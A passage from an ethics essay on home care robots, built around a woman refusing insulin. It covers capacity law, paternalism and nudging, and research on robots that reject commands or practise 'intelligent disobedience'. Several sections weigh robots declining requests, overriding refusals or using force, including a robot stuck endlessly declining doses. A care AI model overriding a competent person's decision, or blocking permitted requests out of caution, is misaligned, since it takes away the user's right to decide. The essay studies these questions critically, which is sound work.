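Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the United Kingdom ratified in 2009, suggests a different approach by giving disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and make decisions that the law recognises, not the mental ability that the English test measures.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention, interprets Article 12 strictly. It holds that an impairment must never be a ground for denying someone legal capacity, a view that the Carter Center's *General Comment No. 1 on Equal Recognition Before the Law* reproduces. The committee's *General comment No. 1 (2014)* opposes substitute decision-making, which it defines to include removing a person's legal capacity for even a single decision. Finding that a woman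 cannot decide about insulin and then treating her in her best interests appears to fit that definition.

The committee wants states to replace such arrangements with supported decision-making, in which people she trusts help her understand the choice and express her wishes. If they cannot establish her wishes despite real efforts, they should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences, rather than on what others think is good for her. States have been slow to adopt this. In extracts collected by the International Disability Alliance (2025), the committee still criticises Finland for the large number of disabled people under guardianship.

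Both approaches would first require the robot to help her understand the decision. It could explain the insulin again in shorter sentences, show her the glucose reading, or call a friend whose explanations she follows. If none of this works, only the English test allows a carer to conclude that her refusal does not settle the matter.

The committee's approach is attractive because it removes the temptation to end a difficult conversation by declaring the other person incompetent. But it gives little guidance if a woman who spent forty years carefully managing her diabetes has forgotten that she has it. Her longstanding will is to stay well and her present preference is to be left alone. Someone has to decide which to follow, and that person exercises much the same power as a substitute decision-maker.

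### Paternalism

English law's treatment of competent adults resembles the position John Stuart Mill defended in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may force an adult to do something only to prevent harm to others: "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." One of his reasons was that people usually know and care more about their own lives than outsiders do, so outsiders who interfere will often get it wrong. He also thought people develop judgment and character by making choices, including bad ones.

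Mill argued that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he wants to cross the river, not fall into it. If the man knows that the bridge may give way and wants to risk it, the passer-by may only warn him. Philosophers now call the first intervention soft paternalism, since the man's choice was not informed. Stopping a man who understands the risk would be hard paternalism.

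A user who asks for a second dose because she has forgotten the first is like the man who does not know the bridge is unsafe, and the robot can decline and tell her why. A user who refuses insulin because she wrongly thinks she has already had it is also like him, except that there is usually time to correct her. A user who knows exactly what she is refusing is like the man who accepts the risk, and only hard paternalism could justify forcing the insulin on her.

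Mill's critics think he overestimated people. H. L. A. Hart complained in 1963 that Mill gave the typical adult the psychology of a middle-aged man whose desires are settled and little affected by outside influences. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly argues that people predictably choose badly by their own standards, for example by giving too little weight to the future, and that the state is sometimes justified in stopping them. A person who wants to see their grandchildren grow up but refuses an injection every morning out of fear of needles seems to be one of Conly's cases.

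However, an injection intrudes on a person's body in a way that the cigarette ban Conly favors does not. The critics also rely on evidence about how people in general go wrong, which doesn't show that a particular woman is wrong or that a robot knows better. Gerald Dworkin's 1972 reply to Mill is more useful to a designer. Dworkin suggested that rational people would agree beforehand to limited interference as insurance against their own lapses. A user could agree on a good day to let the robot nag her on bad ones, although someone must then decide how far that agreement binds her.

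### Autonomy among other people

In Mill's example, the passer-by and the man at the bridge are strangers. A woman who depends on a daughter, a nurse and a machine to get through the day is independent in a different way, and defenders of relational autonomy argue that philosophers should treat lives like hers as the normal case. They hold that people develop and keep the ability to make their own decisions through relationships, and can lose it through bad ones. On this account, leaving someone alone with a choice does not always respect their autonomy.

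Li (2022), in *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era*, argues that robots can affect autonomy in several directions at once. In one example, a robot stops a user from leaving the building for safety reasons. If the user cannot make safe decisions alone, letting the robot decide may protect some of her autonomy, but it also takes away a free choice. Li also interviewed a caregiver in a Suzhou nursing home about a robot that handled residents' toileting. The robot freed residents from depending on a nurse but gave them less freedom than the nurse had, because they had to lie still in a fixed position while it rubbed against their skin. The staff eventually took the job back.

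In the case of the refused insulin, a relational account focuses on why she is refusing. Perhaps the nurse who used to give the injection also stayed for coffee, and the robot does not. Her refusal may then be competent and informed, so she would pass the English test, but it is partly a response to losing company. Visits might make her willing to take insulin again without anyone overriding her.

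The same reasoning can be abused. If other people are part of what makes a person autonomous, a daughter may claim to know what her mother "really" wants and tell the robot to act on that. Relational accounts give a stronger reason to support the mother better than to reinterpret her clear refusal.

### Dementia, bad mornings and advance instructions

Dementia gradually reduces a person's capacity to make decisions. A user in the early stages may need a second explanation and then decide well. Later, she may understand each sentence but forget the first by the time she hears the last. Many people with dementia are also clearer at some times of day than at others, so the robot or carer should discuss her insulin at one of the clearer times if the dose can safely wait.

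Diabetes can itself impair the mind, but this rarely gives a home robot good reason to inject insulin. A user confused by low blood sugar may lack the capacity to refuse insulin, but she needs sugar instead. Advanced ketoacidosis can also cause confusion, and it does require insulin, but as part of emergency hospital treatment. An injection at home despite the user's refusal is more likely to help someone with dementia whose blood sugar is high and who no longer believes that she has diabetes.

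She could have left instructions under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which lets an adult with capacity refuse a specified treatment for a time when she no longer has capacity. If this advance decision is valid and applies to the situation, it has the same effect as a refusal she makes with capacity at the time. Mr Justice Poole confirmed in a 2025 judgment that such a decision can lead doctors to withhold life-sustaining treatment regardless of the person's best interests.

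For most treatments, she can make the decision in everyday language and without writing it down. Refusing life-sustaining treatment requires a signed and witnessed document stating that the refusal applies even if her life is at risk. She could therefore refuse a future vitamin by telling the robot, but if she has type 1 diabetes, she could not refuse future insulin this way, however clearly the robot recorded her instruction.

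An advance decision fails if she withdrew it while she still had capacity, or if she later gave someone else authority over the same treatment. It also fails if she did something clearly inconsistent with it, or if circumstances she did not anticipate would have changed her mind. A robot that matched the words "no insulin" in a stored file could not properly check any of this. Poole's judgment concerned the difficulties that arise when someone makes an advance decision but does not arrange for clinicians to see it. It suggests a more limited use for the robot, which could show the document to the ambulance crew.

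Some users would want the opposite instruction: "If I ever refuse insulin because I am confused, give it to me anyway." This is a request for treatment, so it cannot be an advance decision. Ruck Keene explains that it would count as evidence of the user's past wishes when others judge her best interests, and would carry more weight if it were in writing. The instruction could not authorise the robot to inject her whenever it assessed her as confused.

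Philosophers also disagree about whether a person's earlier wishes should override their present ones. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that people's considered plans for their lives should govern their treatment in dementia, even if they now seem content with something else. Rebecca Dresser replied that carers should attend to the patient in front of them, who may have no connection with those plans. English law is close to Dworkin's position on advance refusals of treatment. Ruck Keene points out that such a refusal may bind doctors even if the person indicates at the time that she does not want it followed. If a robot withheld insulin from a woman now asking for it, because of a document she no longer remembers, it would be following a defensible rule, but the result would be disturbing.

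### What a robot can detect

A robot could help with parts of the capacity test. It could ask the user to explain in her own words what the insulin does, repeat the question a few minutes later, and compare her speech with how she normally talks. A connected glucose sensor could reveal a physical cause of confusion. Assessing communication is riskier, because a robot that cannot follow the speech of someone who has had a stroke may wrongly conclude that she cannot communicate. Assessing whether she can weigh information is riskier still, because it requires some understanding of what she cares about and whether her reasons are coherent.

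Even an accurate detector would often be wrong when it flagged a refusal as incompetent. Suppose that users make 1,000 refusals and lack capacity in 50 of them. A detector that is right 90 percent of the time in both groups would flag 45 of those 50, along with 95 of the 950 competent refusals. Only 32 percent of the 140 flagged refusals would be incompetent. English courts decide disputes about capacity on the balance of probabilities, so a flag alone would fall well short of proving that a user lacked capacity.

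If the robot overrides a competent woman, it uses force on someone entitled to refuse, and she may unplug it and lose its help altogether. If it accepts a refusal from a woman who lacks capacity, she may die of a decision that was never really hers. Let W be the harm of overriding a competent refusal, L the harm of accepting an incompetent one, and p the probability that she lacks capacity. A robot that minimised expected harm would override her whenever p is greater than W/(W + L). For the vitamin, L is almost zero, so the robot would have to be nearly certain that she lacks capacity. If L were nine times W for the insulin, it would override her whenever p is above 10 percent.

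That means overriding people who are very probably competent, which looks like hard paternalism presented as caution. Some ethicists, notably Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, defend a milder version, in which a riskier choice requires a higher standard of capacity. Under English law, carers first ask whether she can decide, and they consider what would be best for her only if she cannot. A robot could respect that order by calling someone qualified to assess her when L is high, while never treating the size of the danger as evidence that she is confused.

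### Putting autonomy first

Tom Sorell and Heather Draper worked on ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted the household robot Care-O-bot as a companion for older people living alone. Their 2014 paper, *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, lists six values that such a robot should promote. Autonomy means setting one's own goals and choosing the means. Independence is being able to pursue those goals without other people's permission or help, and enablement is having the means to do so. The others are safety, privacy and social connectedness. Sorell and Draper argue that autonomy should normally prevail when the six values conflict.

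Sorell and Draper see no reason to apply different standards to older and younger adults unless the older person is cognitively impaired. Their main reason is that an older person is no less an adult than a younger one. A middle-aged man can depend on his daughter for meals and laundry without letting her choose his friends. Many younger people are forgetful or unsteady on their feet, and nobody takes away their right to make mistakes.

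Under this ranking, a user who would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame should be able to switch off the robot's prompts. A sensor that detects untaken tablets might alert her rather than a remote carer, leaving her free to take them or not. The robot should not normally report on her or let anyone in without her permission. She may even decide what counts as an emergency, so that a fall she can cope with need not bring outsiders into her home. Sorell repeats part of the argument in Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear* (2017), saying that robots and relatives should neither prevent nor tell others about a competent adult's decision if it leads only to minor injury.

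Sorell and Draper accept, however, that a threat to the user's life or physical well-being can outweigh autonomy. They want a high threshold for major harm, because safety rules based on a low one would leave the user little freedom. What counts as major also depends on age, since a fall that is tolerable at 45 may be serious at 90. The harm from refusing the vitamin is well below any sensible threshold. The harm from refusing insulin in type 1 diabetes is above it, and in that case the framework protects a competent refusal less than English law does.

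Their discussion of the order to drop a user from a balcony shows why they make this exception. They say the robot should not comply even if the request is competent, because it could not normally tell that it was. This is a good argument for declining a request, but not for overriding a refusal. A robot that cannot tell whether a refusal of insulin is competent has no more reason to force the injection than to accept the refusal, and the legal presumption of capacity favors accepting it.

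The framework also assumes a user with only moderate physical disability and nearly complete cognitive functioning, so it does not cover the hardest insulin cases. Even for the users it covers, it does not fully settle how the robot should behave. Sorell and Draper observe that the robot is partly a servant, who would put the insulin pen away when told to, and partly a nurse, who would ask why the user did not want it. They suggest agreeing on some of this when the robot enters the home, so that the user can choose how much nursing she will accept.

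### The robot as moral avatar

Ranking autonomy first still applies the same ranking to everyone. In *Machine Ethics in Care*, Misselhorn (2024) objects to letting ethicists decide how a care robot should weigh its user's values. Drawing on John Rawls, Misselhorn argues that reasonable people disagree about moral questions even after careful thought, because evidence is complex, moral concepts are vague and people's experiences differ. Each person therefore has a right to make her own moral decisions, especially if they mainly affect her. Experts who set the weights without consulting her would be paternalistic.

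Misselhorn proposes that the robot act as a "moral avatar", an extension of its user's moral character. Designers would first interview people in need of care to find out which values matter to them, such as health, privacy and autonomy. The robot would then take each user through scenarios, asking, for instance, how insistently it should intervene if she stops moving. From her answers it would infer a profile of how she ranks those values, which it would apply to new situations and revise as she responds. She could correct any of its decisions at any time.

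Two users with the same diabetes would then have robots that behave differently. A user who worries about her health might get three reminders and a question about breakfast, and one who hates fuss might get a single reminder. This seems clearly better than giving both the same factory setting.

Someone might object that a person who delegates moral decisions gives up part of her moral autonomy, which Kant considered the source of human dignity. Misselhorn answers that the robot decides only where the person cannot, and that she exercises her own moral judgment in training it. Another objection is that people who need care are dependent and vulnerable, so autonomy is the wrong value to build care around. Misselhorn finds this patronising towards those who want to run their own lives, and adds that nobody should have to use such a robot.

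The reply to the Kantian raises a more serious difficulty when combined with the proposal's limits. A user who is awake and competent can correct the avatar, so her refusal of insulin is final and the profile affects only how the robot asks. The profile would determine the decision only if she could not make it herself, but Misselhorn restricts the proposal to users without cognitive impairment. For other users, the avatar would resemble an advance instruction that the robot had inferred from their answers to a questionnaire. English law would probably treat the profile as some evidence of their past wishes, but the profile could not make the robot their legal representative, because an attorney for health decisions must be an adult human.

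The profile could also make her less free to change her mind. If she has always ranked health first, the robot may treat today's refusal as out of character and press her harder than it would press someone else.

### Owners, relatives, clinicians and makers

The buyer of a care robot may choose the model and return the robot, but owning it gives the buyer no authority over the body of the person it serves. A daughter who pays for a home carer has no right to make the carer inject her mother over her mother's protests, and paying for a robot does not give her that right.

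In England and Wales, kinship alone does not give relatives the right to decide for a parent who has lost capacity, though they often assume it does. A mother can appoint her daughter under a lasting power of attorney, a registered document that lets one person decide for another. The daughter can then make health decisions only when her mother lacks capacity, or when she reasonably believes that her mother does. Her authority covers life-sustaining treatment only if the document expressly says so, and a valid advance decision overrides it unless the mother later gave her authority over that treatment. Without a power of attorney, carers should consult the daughter about her mother's best interests, but a robot that treats instructions from the daughter's phone as her mother's own gives her authority she does not legally have.

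Carers also have interests, since a parent's refusal may mean they spend the night at a hospital. Sorell and Draper consider giving the user's autonomy less weight as the burden on carers grows, but decline to do so for the moderately disabled users they have in mind. They place the burden of proof on any carer who claims a veto. This seems right when a user refuses insulin, although a daughter may fairly say she will no longer take the robot's calls at night.

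Clinicians have the best claim to decide which dose is safe and whether the user has capacity, but this does not entitle them to impose treatment on a user who has it. The manufacturer has the weakest claim to decide but the greatest practical influence, because its default settings operate in thousands of homes before any user has expressed a view. It also has an interest in avoiding lawsuits, which may differ from what users want.

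### Who answers when it goes wrong

Misselhorn argues that even the most sophisticated moral machine cannot bear responsibility, because it lacks consciousness and free will. People or companies must therefore answer for what a robot does.

If the robot accepts her refusal and she falls ill, the people treating her have generally done nothing wrong by respecting her decision, provided she was competent and informed. They may still be liable in negligence if the robot misheard a yes as a no, or if it recorded signs of confusion for a week and nobody had arranged to read them. If the robot brings a second dose on request because she has forgotten taking the first, the manufacturer will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an elderly user forgetting.

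Suppose a care robot injects a patient against her will. Touching a competent person without her consent can be a battery even if it does her good, and the official commentary on the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lists battery and false imprisonment among the claims from which carers of people who lack capacity need protection. Whoever authorised the injection would have to show that this protection covered them. The law on advance decisions to refuse treatment tends to favour preserving life. A person who gives treatment is liable only if satisfied that a valid and applicable refusal exists, while a person who withholds it is protected by a reasonable belief that one does.

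Injured users can also sue manufacturers over defective products. The EU's Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, and claimants do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But it compensates for losses such as death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. A woman whom a robot held down to give her a correct dose of insulin may have suffered none of these, so product liability gives manufacturers a stronger incentive to prevent illness than to respect refusals.

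Safety regulation has a similar gap. As of October 2026, the EU's Machinery Directive still governs most robots, but the Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, will replace it on 20 January 2027. Under the new rules, machines that learn or act with some independence must stay within their defined task, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Where relevant, they must also communicate what they are about to do and why. A robot could meet that requirement by announcing an injection and then giving it without waiting for an answer.

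The EU's AI Act already bans systems that exploit a person's age or disability to distort their behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. Its duties for high-risk systems, which would probably cover a robot that gives insulin, do not apply yet. They include human oversight, meaning that people can disregard the system's output or stop it. But the Act makes the "deployer" responsible for organising that oversight, and this term excludes private individuals using a system for personal purposes. In a nursing home, staff appointed by the home, rather than the resident, would formally have the power to stop the robot.

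The international safety standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, dates from 2014, and ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more generally. The 2014 edition covers robots that fetch things, carry people or support their movement, and it treats a wrong autonomous decision as a hazard for the maker to reduce. But it excludes medical devices, and a robot that injects insulin would almost certainly be one. A robot that only brings the insulin pen might fall within the standard, but its maker would still have to decide whether putting the pen away after a refusal is a hazard or the correct response.

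## What a robot can do between obeying and overriding

When a user refuses insulin, a tabletop device that can only talk must either drop the subject or keep talking. A robot that has arms, can read the user's glucose level and can make phone calls has many more options, and most of them neither simply obey the refusal nor override it. Respect for autonomy and harm prevention conflict only if none of the robot's options satisfies both.

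Between obeying and overriding, a robot's actions range roughly in strength from asking a question to putting a hand on the person's arm. Stronger actions usually take more of the decision away from the person and can prevent more harm, but not always. A clumsy attempt at persuasion can work less well than a question.

### Asking, informing, waiting and offering alternatives

Asking why she refuses barely limits her autonomy, since she doesn't have to answer, and her answer can prevent serious harm if she has skipped breakfast or already injected herself. But Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, warns that people may find a robot's requests for clarification intrusive or distracting, especially if they come often or at a bad moment. If the robot demanded a reason every time she refused a vitamin, she would have to justify even minor choices to a machine in her own home.

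Informing her means giving her the glucose reading, or telling her that the log shows no dose since yesterday. If she was mistaken about either, this increases her autonomy, because her next answer will be based on the facts. It doesn't prevent harm from a considered refusal, only harm from mistakes. The robot's choice of facts can also become persuasion, for example if it mentions only amputations and comas. Mirsky cites a study by Vered and colleagues in which human operators trusted an automated system more, and performed better, when they could ask for information as they needed it instead of receiving explanations in a fixed order. Patients may respond differently from operators, but the result suggests that the robot should give her the reading and then let her ask for the rest.

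If the insulin can be delayed, the robot can wait and ask again in case she has changed her mind. But each repetition adds pressure, and if she says yes on the tenth request, she may only want the robot to stop asking.

Offering an alternative is the most promising mild action because it can fully satisfy both respect for autonomy and harm prevention. A patient who refuses an injection might agree to inject herself in the bedroom or let a neighbour do it. But the robot has to guess what she objects to, and if it guesses wrong, it may offer her other ways to have an injection she doesn't want at all.

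### Persuading and nudging

A robot that tries to persuade the woman in its care is no longer neutral about her answer. It might say, "You wanted to be well for the wedding on Saturday." That may be true and relevant, and she can reply that she no longer cares about the wedding. An honest argument like this respects her judgment because she can weigh it and reject it. Persuasion threatens her autonomy when it works by wearing her down or frightening her. A robot is well equipped to do both because it never tires and can store everything she has told it.

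A care robot can nudge its user without giving an argument. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the word "nudge" for subtle ways of changing what people do without laws or regulations, such as a cash machine that returns the card before it pays out, so that customers do not forget the card. A care robot could put the insulin pen next to the coffee cup, or let its head droop when its user says no.

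Borenstein and Arkin write in *Robotic Nudges* that robots can nudge in ways that other devices cannot. Robots can gesture, come closer, touch people and rearrange a room, and some evidence suggests that a physically present robot influences people more than a figure on a screen. Borenstein and Arkin also see two differences from nudges between people. A designer can control a robot's behavior more precisely than one person can control another's, and the user may be able to choose which nudges the robot is allowed to use.

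Borenstein and Arkin accept, at least provisionally, that nudging people for their own good can be justified, as when an employer pays a pension contribution automatically. They are more interested in robots that nudge people to treat others better, for instance by tapping a parent who is working while a child sits alone in front of the television. This goes beyond paternalism because the parent is not the one who benefits. A nudge to take insulin is easier to defend because it benefits the person being nudged, but it still faces the objection that it manipulates a rational adult.

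Thaler and Sunstein reply that a nudge neither blocks a choice nor makes it much harder. This is a good defence of putting the pen by the coffee cup before she has made a decision. It is weaker once she has refused, because the robot is then trying to reverse her decision without her noticing, and her freedom to refuse again is worth little if she doesn't know she is being nudged. Letting her choose the nudges beforehand is a better reply, as long as she makes the choice herself and her daughter doesn't make it for her.

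*Robotic Nudges for Moral Improvement through Stoic Practice* (2019) proposes robots that nudge people towards contemplative exercises, which would improve their moral thinking over time. By analogy, a care robot could nudge its user to sit down and look at her glucose reading before she answers, whatever her answer turns out to be. This seems the easiest kind of nudge to justify, because it helps her think while leaving the decision to her.

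One practical test is whether the nudge would still work if the robot announced it. Leaving the pen by the cup would, but the drooping head works only if she half believes, falsely, that somebody is disappointed. Signs of disapproval can also backfire. Borenstein and Arkin imagine a robot that detects smoke and keeps asking its user not to smoke, and they expect that the user may get angry and start avoiding the robot. If a woman puts her robot away because it shows disapproval about her insulin, she loses its reminders too. Techniques that work for insulin will also work for selling her whatever the manufacturer wants.

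### Escalating

Escalation brings in a person who can examine her, judge whether she has the capacity to refuse, and perhaps persuade her to take insulin. It can prevent most of the harm, although a nurse has no more right than a robot to force insulin on a competent woman. It also takes away her control over who knows about her health.

Arnold and Scheutz, in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, ask whether a robot works for the person in front of it, for the clinic or relatives who bought it, or for the wider community. They also ask what it should do with the things people tell it. They suggest that when interests conflict, a robot may need to withdraw from the exchange and leave the matter to the people or institutions concerned. Their suggestion is a good reason to escalate, since a robot is a poor substitute for a nurse in an argument about treatment. But they also ask whether people will treat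 the robot as a witness. If a user learns that refusing a dose leads to a call to her daughter, she may say "later" and squirt the dose into the sink. The robot then records a dose she never had, which will mislead the next nurse who reads the log.

The robot can reduce this intrusion by telling her before it calls anyone, letting her choose the contact, and saying only what the contact needs to know. "Please ring your mother this morning" reveals much less than a transcript of the refusal. If she has refused only the vitamin, even that message would be too much.

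Escalation also fails if nobody answers. If each of three contacts has a 70 percent chance of answering, and the chances are independent, the robot will reach nobody about 3 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). In practice the chances are not independent, because a public holiday or a broken internet connection can make all three unreachable at once. The robot therefore can't assume that an alert has reached anyone until a person acknowledges it. It must also start calling by T − (r + v), where T is the latest time at which a visit would still help, r is the time it takes to get an answer and v is the travel time. If no contact can come in time, the robot can call the emergency services, who will probably come, but this may bring strangers into her home over a dose she meant to refuse.

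### Declining and overriding

Physical intervention covers everything stronger than declining to bring the insulin pen, from standing in front of the drawer to taking the pen out of her hand or holding her arm and injecting her. Declining can prevent an overdose if she depends on the robot for the pen, but physical intervention can prevent one even if she can get it herself. Only an injection can prevent ketoacidosis in someone who keeps refusing insulin.

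Declining a harmful request is generally easier to justify than overriding a harmful refusal, partly because bringing the second dose would make the robot a cause of the harm, and partly because patients have a right to refuse treatment but no right to demand it. If declining turns out to be a mistake, the robot can still bring the pen ten minutes later, but it cannot undo an injection. The patient can also still fetch the pen herself or ring the nurse. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) traces the conflicts between autonomy and safety in its elder-care study to "negative autonomy", a person's right to decide without interference, however well-meant. A patient who refuses insulin is claiming this right, whereas one who requests it is asking for help.

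Much of this depends on her being able to manage without the robot. Suppose a stroke has weakened her hands, so that only the robot can give the injection. Her insulin pen spent the weekend on a hot windowsill, so the insulin spoiled and the morning dose did nothing. She feels ill and asks for another. The robot declines because its log shows a full dose at eight. With stronger hands she could inject herself from a new pen, but she has to go without, and she can't use her other options in practice. The delay also harms her, because she spends those hours without working insulin.

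In *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, Mirsky and Stone (2021) give the example of a semi-autonomous wheelchair that should brake or slow down on a congested road, even if there is no immediate danger and the driver keeps pressing the accelerator. When the chair brakes, it stops someone who relies on it from moving, whereas a companion who refuses to push a wheelchair is declining to help.

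A user's dependence therefore makes it harder to justify declining her requests, but no easier to justify overriding her wishes. A woman who cannot push the robot's arm away has at least as strong a claim not to be touched as a woman who can. The robot should decline a dependent user's request only for reasons that would justify stopping an independent user, and it should find someone else who can check its decision. The danger of an overdose justifies withholding the second dose while a nurse looks at the pen, but concern about a user's weight does not justify refusing her a biscuit when she cannot walk to the kitchen.

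Designers can sometimes reduce the user's dependence on the robot. Arnold and Scheutz describe a vehicle for young patients that Demiris worked on with occupational therapists. It could automatically keep a child from hitting obstacles, but the therapists' longer-term aim was for the child to learn to steer. If a user is losing her sight but still has steady hands, an injection pen with a large, loud dial may support her autonomy more than a robot that injects her on request.

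### Rejecting commands

Engineers have mostly studied non-compliance as a question of when a robot should reject a command. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts one:

1. Knowledge: does it know how to do the task?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to?
3. Goal priority and timing: can it do the task right now?
4. Social role and obligation: does its relationship to the speaker oblige it to?
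5. Normative permissibility: would the task violate any principle?

They wrote the last two conditions as logical rules. Let α be the robot and φ the thing someone wants done. The central rule is

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) → goal(α, φ).

The robot adopts an action φ as a goal if it is obliged to do φ and has no permission to leave φ undone. Obligations come from the wishes of people in a supervisory role. If φ could possibly harm anyone, it is unsafe, and every agent has permission to leave it undone. Quartz published a plain-language version of such a rule, which says the robot is "allowed" not to perform a possibly harmful action. The rule does not forbid the action, but a robot with this permission no longer adopts the action as a goal, so in practice it declines.

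In the demonstration, a small humanoid robot stood at the edge of a surface and a person told it to walk forward. It answered that there was no support ahead. When the person repeated the command, it objected that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and it walked. The promise changed the facts, and the rules handle such changes by allowing exceptions. The person and the robot never disagreed about whether falling was bad.

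These rules leave a lot to the designer, as the second dose of insulin shows. An overdose is possible, so the robot declines. The user then says "I'll eat something", which resembles the promise to catch the robot, but the robot cannot be sure that she will eat or that the food will be enough. The designer therefore has to decide which promises the robot should accept. The word "possibly" is also too broad. Even an ordinary dose can cause low blood sugar, so the robot would be allowed to decline that too, unless the designer adds a threshold for how likely the harm must be.

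These example rules do not cover a refusal of care. If the installer registers the daughter as a supervisor and she wants her mother injected, the robot has an obligation to inject, and only the danger of the injection counts against it. A designer could add refused(φ) → per(α, ¬φ), since Briggs and Scheutz left room for further principles. But this rule would only permit the robot not to inject, whereas a competent refusal should prohibit the injection. *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, a later paper by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, covers both when a robot should reject a request and how it should phrase the rejection. "You had a dose at eight" is a better way to decline a second dose than "that is unsafe", because the patient can check it.

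If a robot declines a request, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) think the user should often be able to insist. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, they want the robot to give reasons and the user to have the last word in some situations if she accepts liability. She may insist if only she is at risk, but not if the task endangers others. She may also contest moral objections, such as a robot's refusal to bring beer to an alcoholic, which they rank among the decisions a person can most reasonably dispute.

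Under this scheme, she could insist on the second dose. But Slavkovik and colleagues also write that the user should have no choice when obeying would directly cause serious harm to her or someone else, as when a blind person tells a robot guide dog to walk in front of a car. These statements are compatible only if there is a threshold between acceptable and unacceptable risk to oneself, which the researchers do not specify. A double dose of insulin is probably an unacceptable risk, like walking in front of a car. And if she has forgotten the first dose, her acceptance of liability means nothing, because she does not know what she is accepting.

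### Intelligent disobedience

In *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, Mirsky and Stone (2021) proposed building a robot that could match or surpass a guide dog. Trainers teach guide dogs to ignore the command "hop up", which means "move forward", if obeying would be dangerous. This is called intelligent disobedience, and Mirsky and Stone divide it into five steps. The robot needs standing "global objectives", such as keeping its handler safe. It works out the handler's "local objective", such as reaching a shop, and then how the handler plans to get there. Next, it checks whether the instruction conflicts with the global objectives. If it does, the robot mediates, which can mean waiting, leading the way to another crossing or ignoring the command. Mirsky and Stone would allow the robot to use a reasonable amount of force.

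The dog's use of force seems acceptable because the dog and handler both want to cross the road alive, but only the dog has noticed the car. Similarly, a woman who asks for more insulin because she forgot taking her first dose does not want an overdose.

In *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023*, Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) apply the five steps to Mohammed, a care home resident with breathing problems and depression. He asks a robot to help him relax by fetching a bag that may contain cigarettes. The robot offers chewing gum, but he insists on the bag. The robot infers that he wants to smoke and finds that this conflicts with his health. It declines, apologises and suggests meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse. Paster and colleagues point out that the bag may contain a phone instead, so the robot's inference could be wrong.

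Paster and colleagues admit a more basic problem, which is that their method assumes Mohammed shares the goal of staying healthy, when he may prefer to smoke. If he does, he isn't missing any information, and his case is a real conflict of values. The five steps cannot resolve that conflict because the designer already settled it in the first step, by making Mohammed's health a global objective and leaving out his right to decide. The home's smoking ban partly hides this, because it would also be a reason to decline a visitor's request. If Mohammed wanted to smoke on his own balcony, where nobody else would breathe the smoke, paternalism would be the only reason left to decline his request.

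Later work still assumes shared goals. Mirsky describes disobedience at rising levels of machine autonomy. At level 2 a robot may ignore an unsafe command, and at level 3 it may take control from the person for a limited time. Withholding a second dose would be level 2, and injecting insulin despite a refusal would resemble level 3. Mirsky finds level 3 mainly in navigation, where goals and rules are clear and sensors are reliable, and notes that ethical considerations favor compliance in sensitive fields such as surgery and mental health. She recommends starting with settings where people's and machines' objectives are fully aligned, which excludes cases where a person has considered insulin and refused it.

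*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a guide dog and its handler as players in a mathematical game. The leader (the handler) proposes an action, and the follower (the dog or robot) obeys or disobeys. The leader can recognise actions that reach the goal, but cannot tell harmful actions from harmless ones that do not reach it. The follower can tell all three kinds apart. The leader gets +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm. The follower gets +1 for disobeying a harmful proposal and −1 for disobeying a harmless one. If a safe route to the goal exists and both play optimally, they reach the goal.

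This game assumes that the leader always wants to avoid harm, so the only problem is missing information. It also assumes that disobeying leaves everything as it was. The second assumption holds for a dog standing still at the kerb, and fairly well for declining a second dose, but not for a refusal of the first dose, because the patient gets worse without it.

In the game, declining can lead to what Hornig and Mirsky call a "safety trap," in which the follower can keep preventing harm forever while the leader never reaches the goal. The woman with the spoiled insulin is in a similar situation. Her robot declines each request for more, records another overdose prevented, and does nothing about her blood sugar. Under the game's scoring, the robot does best if she keeps asking. Escalating after her second request would get her out of the trap.

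Whether blind people want such a robot depends on what it may disobey. *Do Looks Matter?* (2025), based on interviews and a large survey, concludes that a robotic guide dog should override unsafe commands and briefly explain itself afterwards. Participants in *Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People* (2025) wanted comprehensive control over the robot. These findings are compatible if the person decides where to go and the robot stops for cars.

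The simplest way for a robot to distinguish missing information from a conflict of values is to tell the user what it knows and see whether she changes her mind. The guide dog may act first at the kerb because there is no time to do this, but when a user refuses insulin at breakfast, the robot has time to explain fully.

### The refused insulin, hour by hour

Suppose the woman has type 1 diabetes and refuses all her insulin from eight in the morning. The times here are invented, and a clinician would have to set them for a real patient.

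At 8:00, the robot asks why, and she tells it to leave her alone. It gives her the glucose reading, says it has no record of a dose today, and stops. It would have stopped sooner if she had refused the vitamin instead.

**10:00.** She has eaten, and her blood sugar has risen. This new information gives the robot a reason to speak again. It offers to let her inject herself or to ask the neighbour in. She says no to both.

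**At 13:00**, the robot makes its best honest argument once and asks her to test for ketones, the acids that build up in ketoacidosis, because an ordinary glucose sensor does not measure them. She refuses the test as well, so the robot has less information as the danger grows.

**15:00.** A nurse's visit would help until about 19:00, and the robot should allow an hour for an answer and an hour for travel. The formula would let it wait until 17:00, but the nurse's office closes then. The robot tells the woman in its care that it is going to call, then calls now, but nobody answers.

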